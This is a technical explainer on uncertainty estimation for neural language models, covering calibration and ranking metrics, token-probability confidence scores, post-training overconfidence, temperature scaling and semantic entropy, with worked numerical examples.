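# Uncertainty estimation for neural language models and its use in reducing errors

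## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is scored

Uncertainty estimation for neural language models means attaching to each output a measure of how likely it is to be wrong. The estimate can be a number, a set of alternative answers or a remark in the answer itself. The models range from small classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative, through translation systems, to the large language models behind chatbots. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so it is hard to tell them apart from the text alone. Research papers mostly call the field uncertainty quantification.

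Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the need for uncertainty estimates with a medical example. A user asks whether the addictive drug Xanax would help with anxiety, and the system replies that it would. An unqualified yes is wrong because the drug has grave side effects and the answer does not distinguish mild symptoms from severe ones. Suppose the system had also computed a probability of 0.3 that its answer was acceptable, and its operators had told it to withhold anything below 0.8. The user would then have received no answer, or a referral to a doctor. The model would have known no more about Xanax, but the user would not have seen its mistake. If the estimate had been 0.95, the same rule would have let the answer through.

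An uncertainty estimate, in the broad sense, is any number, on any scale, that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Confidence is a narrower term for an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a particular output is correct. Papers often use the two words interchangeably, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them because uncertainty in the technical sense applies to a question, while confidence applies to one answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. Its uncertainty about the question is low because its answers vary little. But chatbots commonly pick their words at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one reply in twenty will be "Sydney", and the confidence in that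 reply should be very low.

### From scores to text

A text classifier ends in a list of raw scores, one for each class, which can be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a sentiment classifier scores positive, neutral and negative at 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts the scores to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest, 0.665, is the simplest measure of the classifier's confidence. Only the differences between scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Because the probabilities always add up to one and there is no "none of these" label, the classifier must still divide all the probability among the three labels when its input is gibberish.

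A language model does the same with a much longer list of classes. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. The network reads the question, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to get a probability for each possible next token. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it:

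$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684.

A model's answer depends on the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which makes the output repeatable but does not guarantee the most probable answer. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding chooses A and gives an answer with probability at most 0.30. It misses the answer starting with B, which has probability 0.36. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A family of uncertainty estimation methods uses this variation by asking the question several times and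 measuring how far the answers agree.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes one exact string. It doesn't directly measure whether the answer is true, and it can be low even when the model has learned the correct answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that "10 cents" and the same amount written as a decimal fraction of a dollar are the same answer. Because they are different strings, the probability is split between them. Length also lowers the product. A twenty-token answer has a probability of only 0.36 even if each token has a probability of 0.95.

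### Why a model can be uncertain

A model can spread its probability thinly for quite different reasons, and what one should do about it depends on the reason.

A model may be uncertain because it hasn't learned the one correct answer to a question, in which case it should look the answer up or decline to answer. The question may also be ambiguous. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. Knowing more about films wouldn't tell the model which country the user means, so it should ask. Finally, a model may seem uncertain only because a request has many good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) considers the request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." A model that has learned about twenty desert animals divides its probability among them,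 so each answer has a low probability even though any of them would be correct.

The same paper builds a test set that separates these cases. The researchers started from questions with several correct answers, such as one about the two main factions in the English Civil War. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote each question so that only one answer remained correct. It also wrote a version that accepts any single item from the list, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Finally, it removed a necessary detail from the one-answer version, so that no reading is more plausible than another and the only correct response is to ask for clarification. Human annotators checked every question and had to edit many of these ambiguous ones, which GPT-5 wrote poorly. The final set has 539 questions of each type.

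Outside such a test set, the causes of uncertainty are mixed together. A model that names the wrong faction had no good answer to choose, rather than too many. Ambiguity also hides ignorance, because nobody can tell whether a model has the answer until it is clear what the question means. Ambiguity is also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier count that found it in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries widely used for testing.

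An older division, from statistics, separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfectly informed model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual example of a fair coin flip, which no further training or context would let a language model predict with better than 50% accuracy. Given several models, one can split the total spread of their predictions into a figure for each kind of uncertainty.

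Missing knowledge fits the epistemic category well, but ambiguous questions are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues class them as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not answer "What is the capital of this country?" without being told which country. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask. The same uncertainty is therefore irreducible (aleatoric) if one takes the conversation so far as fixed, and reducible (epistemic) if one counts the questions the system could still put to the user. Questions with several valid answers fit the distinction worst. They count as aleatoric in so far as a perfectly informed model would still spread its probability over the answers. But whereas half of all guesses about a coin flip will be wrong, a model can be unpredictable about which desert animal it names without giving a wrong answer.

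Researchers also disagree outside language modeling about what counts as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if defined as disagreement among the models that still fit the data, but close to zero if defined by how many models still fit. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this conflict and a similar one over aleatoric uncertainty. When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data one collects. That error counts as irreducible if only straight lines are considered, but not if the learner may switch to a curve. The paper also reports an experiment by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, computed by a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice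 they carried nearly the same information.

Kirchhof and colleagues still find these words useful, for instance in choosing which examples to add to a training set, provided that writers define them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with systems that carry out tasks over many steps, keeps the distinction because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. A system should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and search or hand over the task when a fact is doubtful. The paper also finds that the boundary blurs once a system alternates between acting and observing. The practical question is therefore what would reduce the uncertainty, and one can usually answer it without choosing a label.

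### Access to the model

The uncertainty estimates a user can compute depend on the user's access to the model. Many commercial chatbots provide only the text of their replies, which researchers call black-box access. With this access, a user can prompt the model for its confidence, repeat a question and compare the replies, or rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes.

If the provider also returns token probabilities, the user can multiply them, average them or find the least probable token in the answer, all without running the model again. Liang and colleagues call this level of access gray-box. Liu and colleagues recognize only two levels and put most methods that use token probabilities under white-box, so surveys can label the same method differently. Some methods combine levels. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and, in its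 usual form, weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers.

Researchers with full access to a model's weights can read its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from these activations. They can also train or perturb several variants of the model and measure how often the variants disagree. Outsiders can do neither when a company keeps its model on its own servers. One partial workaround, described in Liang and colleagues' survey, is to use the probabilities of a different, open model in place of the closed model's.

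More access to a model gives strictly more information. The internal state determines the token probabilities, which determine how probability is distributed over meanings, and each step loses information. Only testing can show whether a method can use the extra information.

### Calibration and ranking

To test an uncertainty estimate, evaluators compare it with outcomes, so they must first decide which outputs were correct. For a multiple-choice question, they only need to compare letters. For free text, they match the output against a reference answer, use a model to check whether two sentences imply each other, use a large language model to grade the output, or pay people to grade it. Liang and colleagues criticize papers for often leaving this choice unstated and then comparing results that rest on different notions of correctness.

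Once the outcomes are known, an uncertainty estimate can be scored on two largely unrelated qualities, calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Formally, if *p* is the confidence and *c* is the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), perfect calibration means that for every *p*, the average of *c* among all answers with confidence *p* equals *p*. Ranking quality is how well the estimates assign higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so squaring every confidence or rescaling them all to run from 1 to 100 would leave it unchanged.

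The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of hits against false alarms as one moves a threshold, but the number has a simpler reading. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

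$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and it responds to calibration and ranking together:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

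A small example illustrates the three. A system gives ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. Overall accuracy is therefore 60%.

For the ECE, the first group has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The second has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; the two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score over the ten answers is 0.225. For the AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are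 tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 0.6, their average accuracy, they fall into one bin where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't be used to pick out doubtful answers. Liang and colleagues make the same point in general, and add that estimates can also rank answers almost perfectly but have the wrong values. This second fault is easier to repair. Replacing the original confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.8 and 0.4 removes the calibration error without changing the order of the answers.

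| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate when answering half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (average accuracy for all) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% on average |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (corrected) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 20% |

The Brier score, for which lower is better, ranks the three systems sensibly. A system that offers only the average scores 0.24. Separating the better group from the worse one lowers the score by 0.04, to 0.20. The original confidences also separate the groups, but they are too high, which adds 0.025 and brings their score to 0.225. In real use, one has to fit the correction on one set of answers and test it on another, because fitting and testing it on the same ten answers doesn't show that it works.

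Binning gives ECE further weaknesses. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, and the result changes with the number and width of the bins. One variant puts an equal number of answers in each bin, so that no bin is nearly empty. Another, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.2 in the original example.

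Which property matters depends on the use. A rule that declines the most doubtful tenth of all questions needs only a good ranking. A doctor who reads "80%" on a screen needs calibration, and so does any calculation that weighs the consequences of an error against those of declining to answer. Of the 159 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey, 146 test their estimates against the correctness of answers, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. The published scores in those 81 papers therefore do not show whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

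### Error rates when a system may decline

The AUROC summarizes the whole ordering, but someone who deploys a system wants to know how it performs at a particular threshold. In the ten-answer example, a system that answers only the five questions with a confidence of 0.9 gets one wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 20%. It leaves the other five questions unanswered, including two it would have got right.

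The risk-coverage curve shows this trade for every threshold at once. Its horizontal axis is the share answered, which papers call coverage, and its vertical axis is the risk, meaning the error rate among the questions the system does answer. To draw it, sort the answers from the highest confidence to the lowest and compute, for each *k*, the error rate of the first *k*:

$$\text{risk}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - c_i)$$

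In the example, with ties broken at random and the results averaged, the curve stays at 20% until the system answers half the questions. It then climbs through 27%, 31%, 35% and 38% to 40% when the system answers all of them. The mean height of the curve, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 0.27. Random order would give 0.40. An oracle that put all six right answers first would make no errors until the seventh answer and would get 0.11.

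On its own the 0.27 is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many mistakes the model makes in the first place. A strong model with useless estimates can have a lower AURC than a weak model with excellent ones. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of this dependence by asking how much of the distance from random order to the oracle an estimate covers:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

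Here it is about 0.45. A value of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means a random one. A negative value means the estimates are higher for accurate predictions than for errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, 2020) calls such estimates "perverse".

Malinin and Gales use a slightly different curve. They replace rejected answers with correct ones instead of dropping them, as if an infallible expert had taken over, and track the error rate over all the questions. With this curve, the PRR for the ten answers is 5/12, or about 0.42. When answers are simply right or wrong, this version of the PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information on a different scale. It is more useful when quality comes in degrees, as it usually does in translation. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention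 Heads* (2025) explains that the PRR works with continuous quality scores, whereas the AUROC needs a cutoff between good and bad.

Papers also differ in how much of the curve they count. That same paper stops once the system has rejected half of its answers, on the grounds that few applications could tolerate rejecting more, and with this limit the example drops from 0.45 to 0.39. *Why Don't You Know?* stops at 75%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers the full range and leaves tied answers in their original order in the data, so that order can raise or lower the result for an estimate with many ties. The paper gives a similar warning about the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure that many researchers prefer when one outcome is much rarer than the other. A constant score should get the error rate, which would be 0.4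 for the ten answers, but joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives it 0.7. Ratios and areas from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers computed them in the same way.

The ratio can be very informative within one paper. *Why Don't You Know?* uses it to test whether the reason for a model's uncertainty affects the quality of the estimates. The researchers ran 16 methods on five models and averaged the PRR over the models. The plain probability of the output scored 0.58 on questions with a single correct answer, 0.42 on questions that accept any of several answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. All 16 methods scored lower in the last two settings than in the first. Confidence that the model states in words was second best on the single-answer questions, at 0.61, and worst on those with several valid answers, at 0.26.

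Uncertainty estimates come out too high when a question has several valid answers, which makes good answers look doubtful. When a question is ambiguous, the estimates come out too low, and the model answers one reading of it when it should ask which was meant. The newest of the five models date from 2025, so the size of the effect may well be different for current systems. But a test that includes only unambiguous questions with one valid answer each will make an estimate look better than it is, and by the count from Natural Questions, a good part of the questions people type into a search engine are not like that.

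## Confidence from the model's own probabilities

The uncertainty estimates that take the least compute are those that reuse the token probabilities a model calculates as it generates text, so they need no second run and no extra training. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call them single-pass methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*.

### Scores from a single pass

For a classifier, the standard score is the highest class probability. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, subtract it from one to get an uncertainty estimate:

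$$U(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The sentiment classifier described earlier, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has an uncertainty of 0.335.

A generated answer is harder to score, because the score has to combine the distributions from many positions. One option is the product of the token probabilities. Researchers usually take its negative logarithm, because a product of hundreds of fractions soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

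$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity, another of the single-answer measures in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity and length-normalised probability always rank answers in the same order of confidence, so there is no point in comparing their AUROCs.

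Mean token entropy also uses the probabilities of tokens that the model did not write. At each position it measures how widely the distribution spreads over the vocabulary *V*, and then it averages over positions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.6. The entropy at that position is 0.67 if one other token has the remaining 0.4, and 2.15 if forty other tokens have 0.01 each. The other scores are the same in both cases.

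### Long answers

The product of the token probabilities falls with every token, so a long answer in which the model was fairly sure of each token can get the same value as a short one in which it was unsure.

| Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalised probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Two tokens at 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.14 |

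Malinin and Gales used length-normalised probabilities to compare short and long answers fairly, and many later papers did the same. But the correction isn't always an improvement. If the ten tokens at 0.9 are the digits of a long number, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so the unnormalised probability of 0.35 is the better estimate. The last row of the table could be a sentence in which the model is sure of everything except the year. Averaging gives that sentence about the same score as one with no particularly uncertain token.

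### Many wordings, one answer

The product understates confidence if the model divides its probability between wordings, as with the "10 cents" example, even when all answers have the same length. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these strings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model's total probability for Paris is 0.95, but no single string has more than 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings takes repeated sampling, as in semantic entropy.

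A response that takes less computation is to give less weight to tokens that only affect wording. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, first measured how much these tokens contribute to the total uncertainty. They took answers from OPT-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, deleted one token at a time, and used a second network to rate how much each deletion changed the meaning. Deleting most tokens hardly changed the meaning, but together those tokens contributed most of the uncertainty. In one example, the model answers a question about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume with "density of an object". The word "density" answers the question, but "of" had much higher uncertainty.

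Their method, SAR, scales the relevance ratings of an answer's tokens so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights *r* in place of the equal weights of length normalisation:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \left(-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Say the four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.13 and the ordinary geometric mean is 0.60. With weights of 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, the weighted mean rises to 0.77. (The full SAR method also compares several sampled answers with one another.)

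Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, blend the two kinds of weight. Half of a token's weight is its equal share, and the other half depends on its importance *u*:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

The method rates the importance of whole phrases, because words such as "William" and "Shakespeare" belong together, and divides each phrase's importance equally among its tokens. A network with 110 million parameters finds and rates the phrases in one pass, which adds about 1.5% to the computation of a model with 7 billion parameters.

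The gains are modest. With five open models from 2023 and three sets of factual questions, MARS raised the AUROC of single-answer confidence by an average of 2.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On medical questions, which tend to need answers of several sentences, it raised the AUROC only from 62.4 to 62.9. Bakman and colleagues' main comparison is also only with length normalisation, which Duan and colleagues' results suggest is an easy baseline to beat. Duan and colleagues tested their token weights on four chat models and two question sets, with five sampled answers per question. The weights reached an average AUROC of 67.8, compared with 64.4 for length normalisation and 67.5 for the plain sum of negative logarithms, so most of the gain over length normalisation in that test came from undoing the harm it had done.

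Reweighting also cannot recover all the probability lost to paraphrases. If the model writes just "Paris", the 0.5 is the probability of the token that answers the question, so no choice of weights will raise it.

### The case for one greedy answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the plain product is underrated. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probabilistic prediction once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule leads to the entropy over all possible answers. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so this entropy can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from samples. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 1 if the outcome differs from the most probable answer and 0 otherwise. This rule leads to a simpler measure of uncertainty, which is one minus the probability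 of the most probable answer. Greedy decoding usually finds that answer or one nearly as probable.

One simulation used a vocabulary of 20 tokens and four-token answers, which made it small enough for exact calculation. A single greedy answer usually gave a close estimate of the probability of the most likely answer, while estimates of the entropy still varied a good deal after several samples.

The experiments covered six models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three question sets. The greedy answer's probability had an average AUROC of 0.721, slightly above the 0.707 of the best method that sampled ten answers, and it took far less computation. Results were clearly worse when the scored answer was drawn at random instead of greedily, and only slightly better with a more thorough search for the most probable answer. A chatbot that samples its replies would therefore need a separate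 greedy run to use this measure.

The greedy score's lead also comes mainly from short answers. When the models had to reply in full sentences, its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65, not far above chance, and it beat the best sampling method on only three of the six models. This is to be expected, since the score is a product of probabilities and a sentence leaves more room for differences in wording.

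### From overconfident classifiers to overconfident chatbots

These results all concern ranking, not whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. Researchers had doubts about the latter long before chatbots. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used a classifier's highest class probability to detect its mistakes, as well as inputs unlike its training data. The method worked well enough in vision, language and speech that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes it as a baseline that is hard to beat. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that the raw values were misleading as measures of confidence, even though wrong predictions had lower probabilities than right ones, which is all that ranking requires.

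In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their error rates fell. They traced this to the networks' size and to changes in how people built and trained them, but left the reason open. One plausible mechanism is that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 1. This would also raise its confidence on new examples without a matching rise in accuracy.

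Early text classifiers built on pretrained language models did better. Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett trained two such models, BERT and RoBERTa, further on labelled examples. They found in 2020 that the models were fairly well calibrated on texts like those examples and less well calibrated on texts from other sources.

In large language models, post-training can make the probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that, on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was correct. After post-training, the match was significantly worse. Finished models also differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers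 with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4, but only 55% of the time for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

The pattern persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, each before and after post-training. They computed the ECE from the probabilities of all four options, so it also reflected excess probability on wrong options the model did not choose. The average ECE rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.22 after it, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself, since the ECE was still 0.19 when the post-trained models received a plain text prompt without chat formatting. The ECE rose less for the large model in each family than for the small one.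 It went from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of why this happens. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If it assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them lowers the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Training for rewards has no comparable effect. If an answer earns a reward 60% of the time and each alternative earns it less often, the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer, so its probability drifts toward 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention another cause from earlier research. The networks that compute the rewards often give higher rewards to confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are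 right.

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, rather than using a single pass, and grouped the answers by meaning to avoid the paraphrase problem.

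Step-by-step reasoning worsened the calibration of pretrained models as well. On school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy, so the models were underconfident. The steps usually determine the final answer before the model writes it, so a single pass gives the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the steps contain a mistake.

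*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers optimise for accuracy and mostly do not measure calibration. The newest models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested are from 2025, and commercial models may have improved since. Aichberger and colleagues found that on short answers, scored by word overlap with the reference, the greedy probability had an average AUROC of 0.83 for pretrained models and 0.82 for post-trained ones. Post-training therefore seems to distort the probabilities' values much more than their order, which is somewhat reassuring because wrong values can be corrected.

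### Correcting the values afterwards

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It leaves the network as it is and divides all its raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To find *T*, one runs the trained model on a validation set of a few hundred or thousand labelled examples that it was not trained on, and stores the raw scores. A search then picks the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest average log probability. The system divides the raw scores for every new input by this *T*. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. Guo and colleagues found that this method was the fastest of those they compared and often the most effective. Chatbots also use the same formula to make sampled text more or less varied.

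*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast alternatives to large language models, points out that temperature scaling leaves accuracy the same, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which class comes first. It can, however, change the order of confidences across different inputs. For example, an input with scores of 10, 9.2 and 0 has a top probability of 0.69, and one with scores of 10, 8.3 and 8.3 has a top probability of 0.73. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.60 and 0.54, which reverses their order. This can't happen with two classes, where the confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, but with more classes temperature scaling can change the AUROC a little.

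Isotonic regression works on the finished confidence instead, or on any other score, such as perplexity, so it doesn't need the raw scores. It does need validation answers marked right or wrong. The method sorts these answers by score and gives each one a value, choosing the values that fit the outcomes with the least squared error while never decreasing along the sorted list. Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The drop from 1 to 0 breaks the rule, so the method replaces both values with their average and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new answer with a confidence of 0.65 would get 0.5.

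Because the map never decreases, it preserves the ranking of the answers, apart from ties such as the one between 0.6 and 0.7. It therefore can't improve a poor ranking much. The example also shows the method's weakness, since five answers are too few to justify confidences of 0 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape but needs plenty of data to do so, while temperature scaling fits only one number and needs less data. For two-class problems, Platt scaling lies between them, multiplying the score by one fitted number and adding another.

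All these corrections depend on the validation data resembling the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose that, of the answers with a raw confidence of 0.9, 85% are right on familiar topics and 50% on unfamiliar ones. If six in seven of these answers in the validation set are on familiar topics, 80% are right, and the fitted map turns 0.9 into 0.8. If only half are on familiar topics once the system is in use, 67.5% are right, but the map still returns 0.8 because its only input is the score. A new model also needs a new fit. Ou and colleagues found that larger models gave lower uncertainty estimates with every method they tested, so a threshold or temperature chosen for one model can't simply be carried over to another.

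## Agreement between repeated answers

Unlike such corrections, repeated sampling can recover the probability that a model divides between different wordings of one answer, because we can group the sampled answers by meaning.

The samples show roughly how the model distributes its probability. If it has learned a fact well, nearly all the probability goes to wordings of one answer. Otherwise, the probability usually spreads over several answers, and the samples differ in meaning. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The paper calls such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations.

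How much the samples vary depends on the temperature, the number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. With three possible answers and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, two samples match 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, 77% of the time at 0.5, and 39% of the time at 2. At a temperature of 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding and every answer is the same, so there is no variation to measure, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence*. A high temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling mattered little.

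### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the best-known measure of agreement, semantic entropy. It takes five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Take the answers in pairs and test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. A language model does this with the question attached to both answers, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.
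3. Put answers that entail each other into one group. A new answer only has to match one member of a group to join it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
5. Compute the entropy of these totals.

If *P(c)* is the total for group *c*, the last step is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

When token probabilities are not available, *P(c)* can be the share of samples that fall in group *c*. Farquhar and colleagues call this variant discrete semantic entropy and found that it worked about as well.

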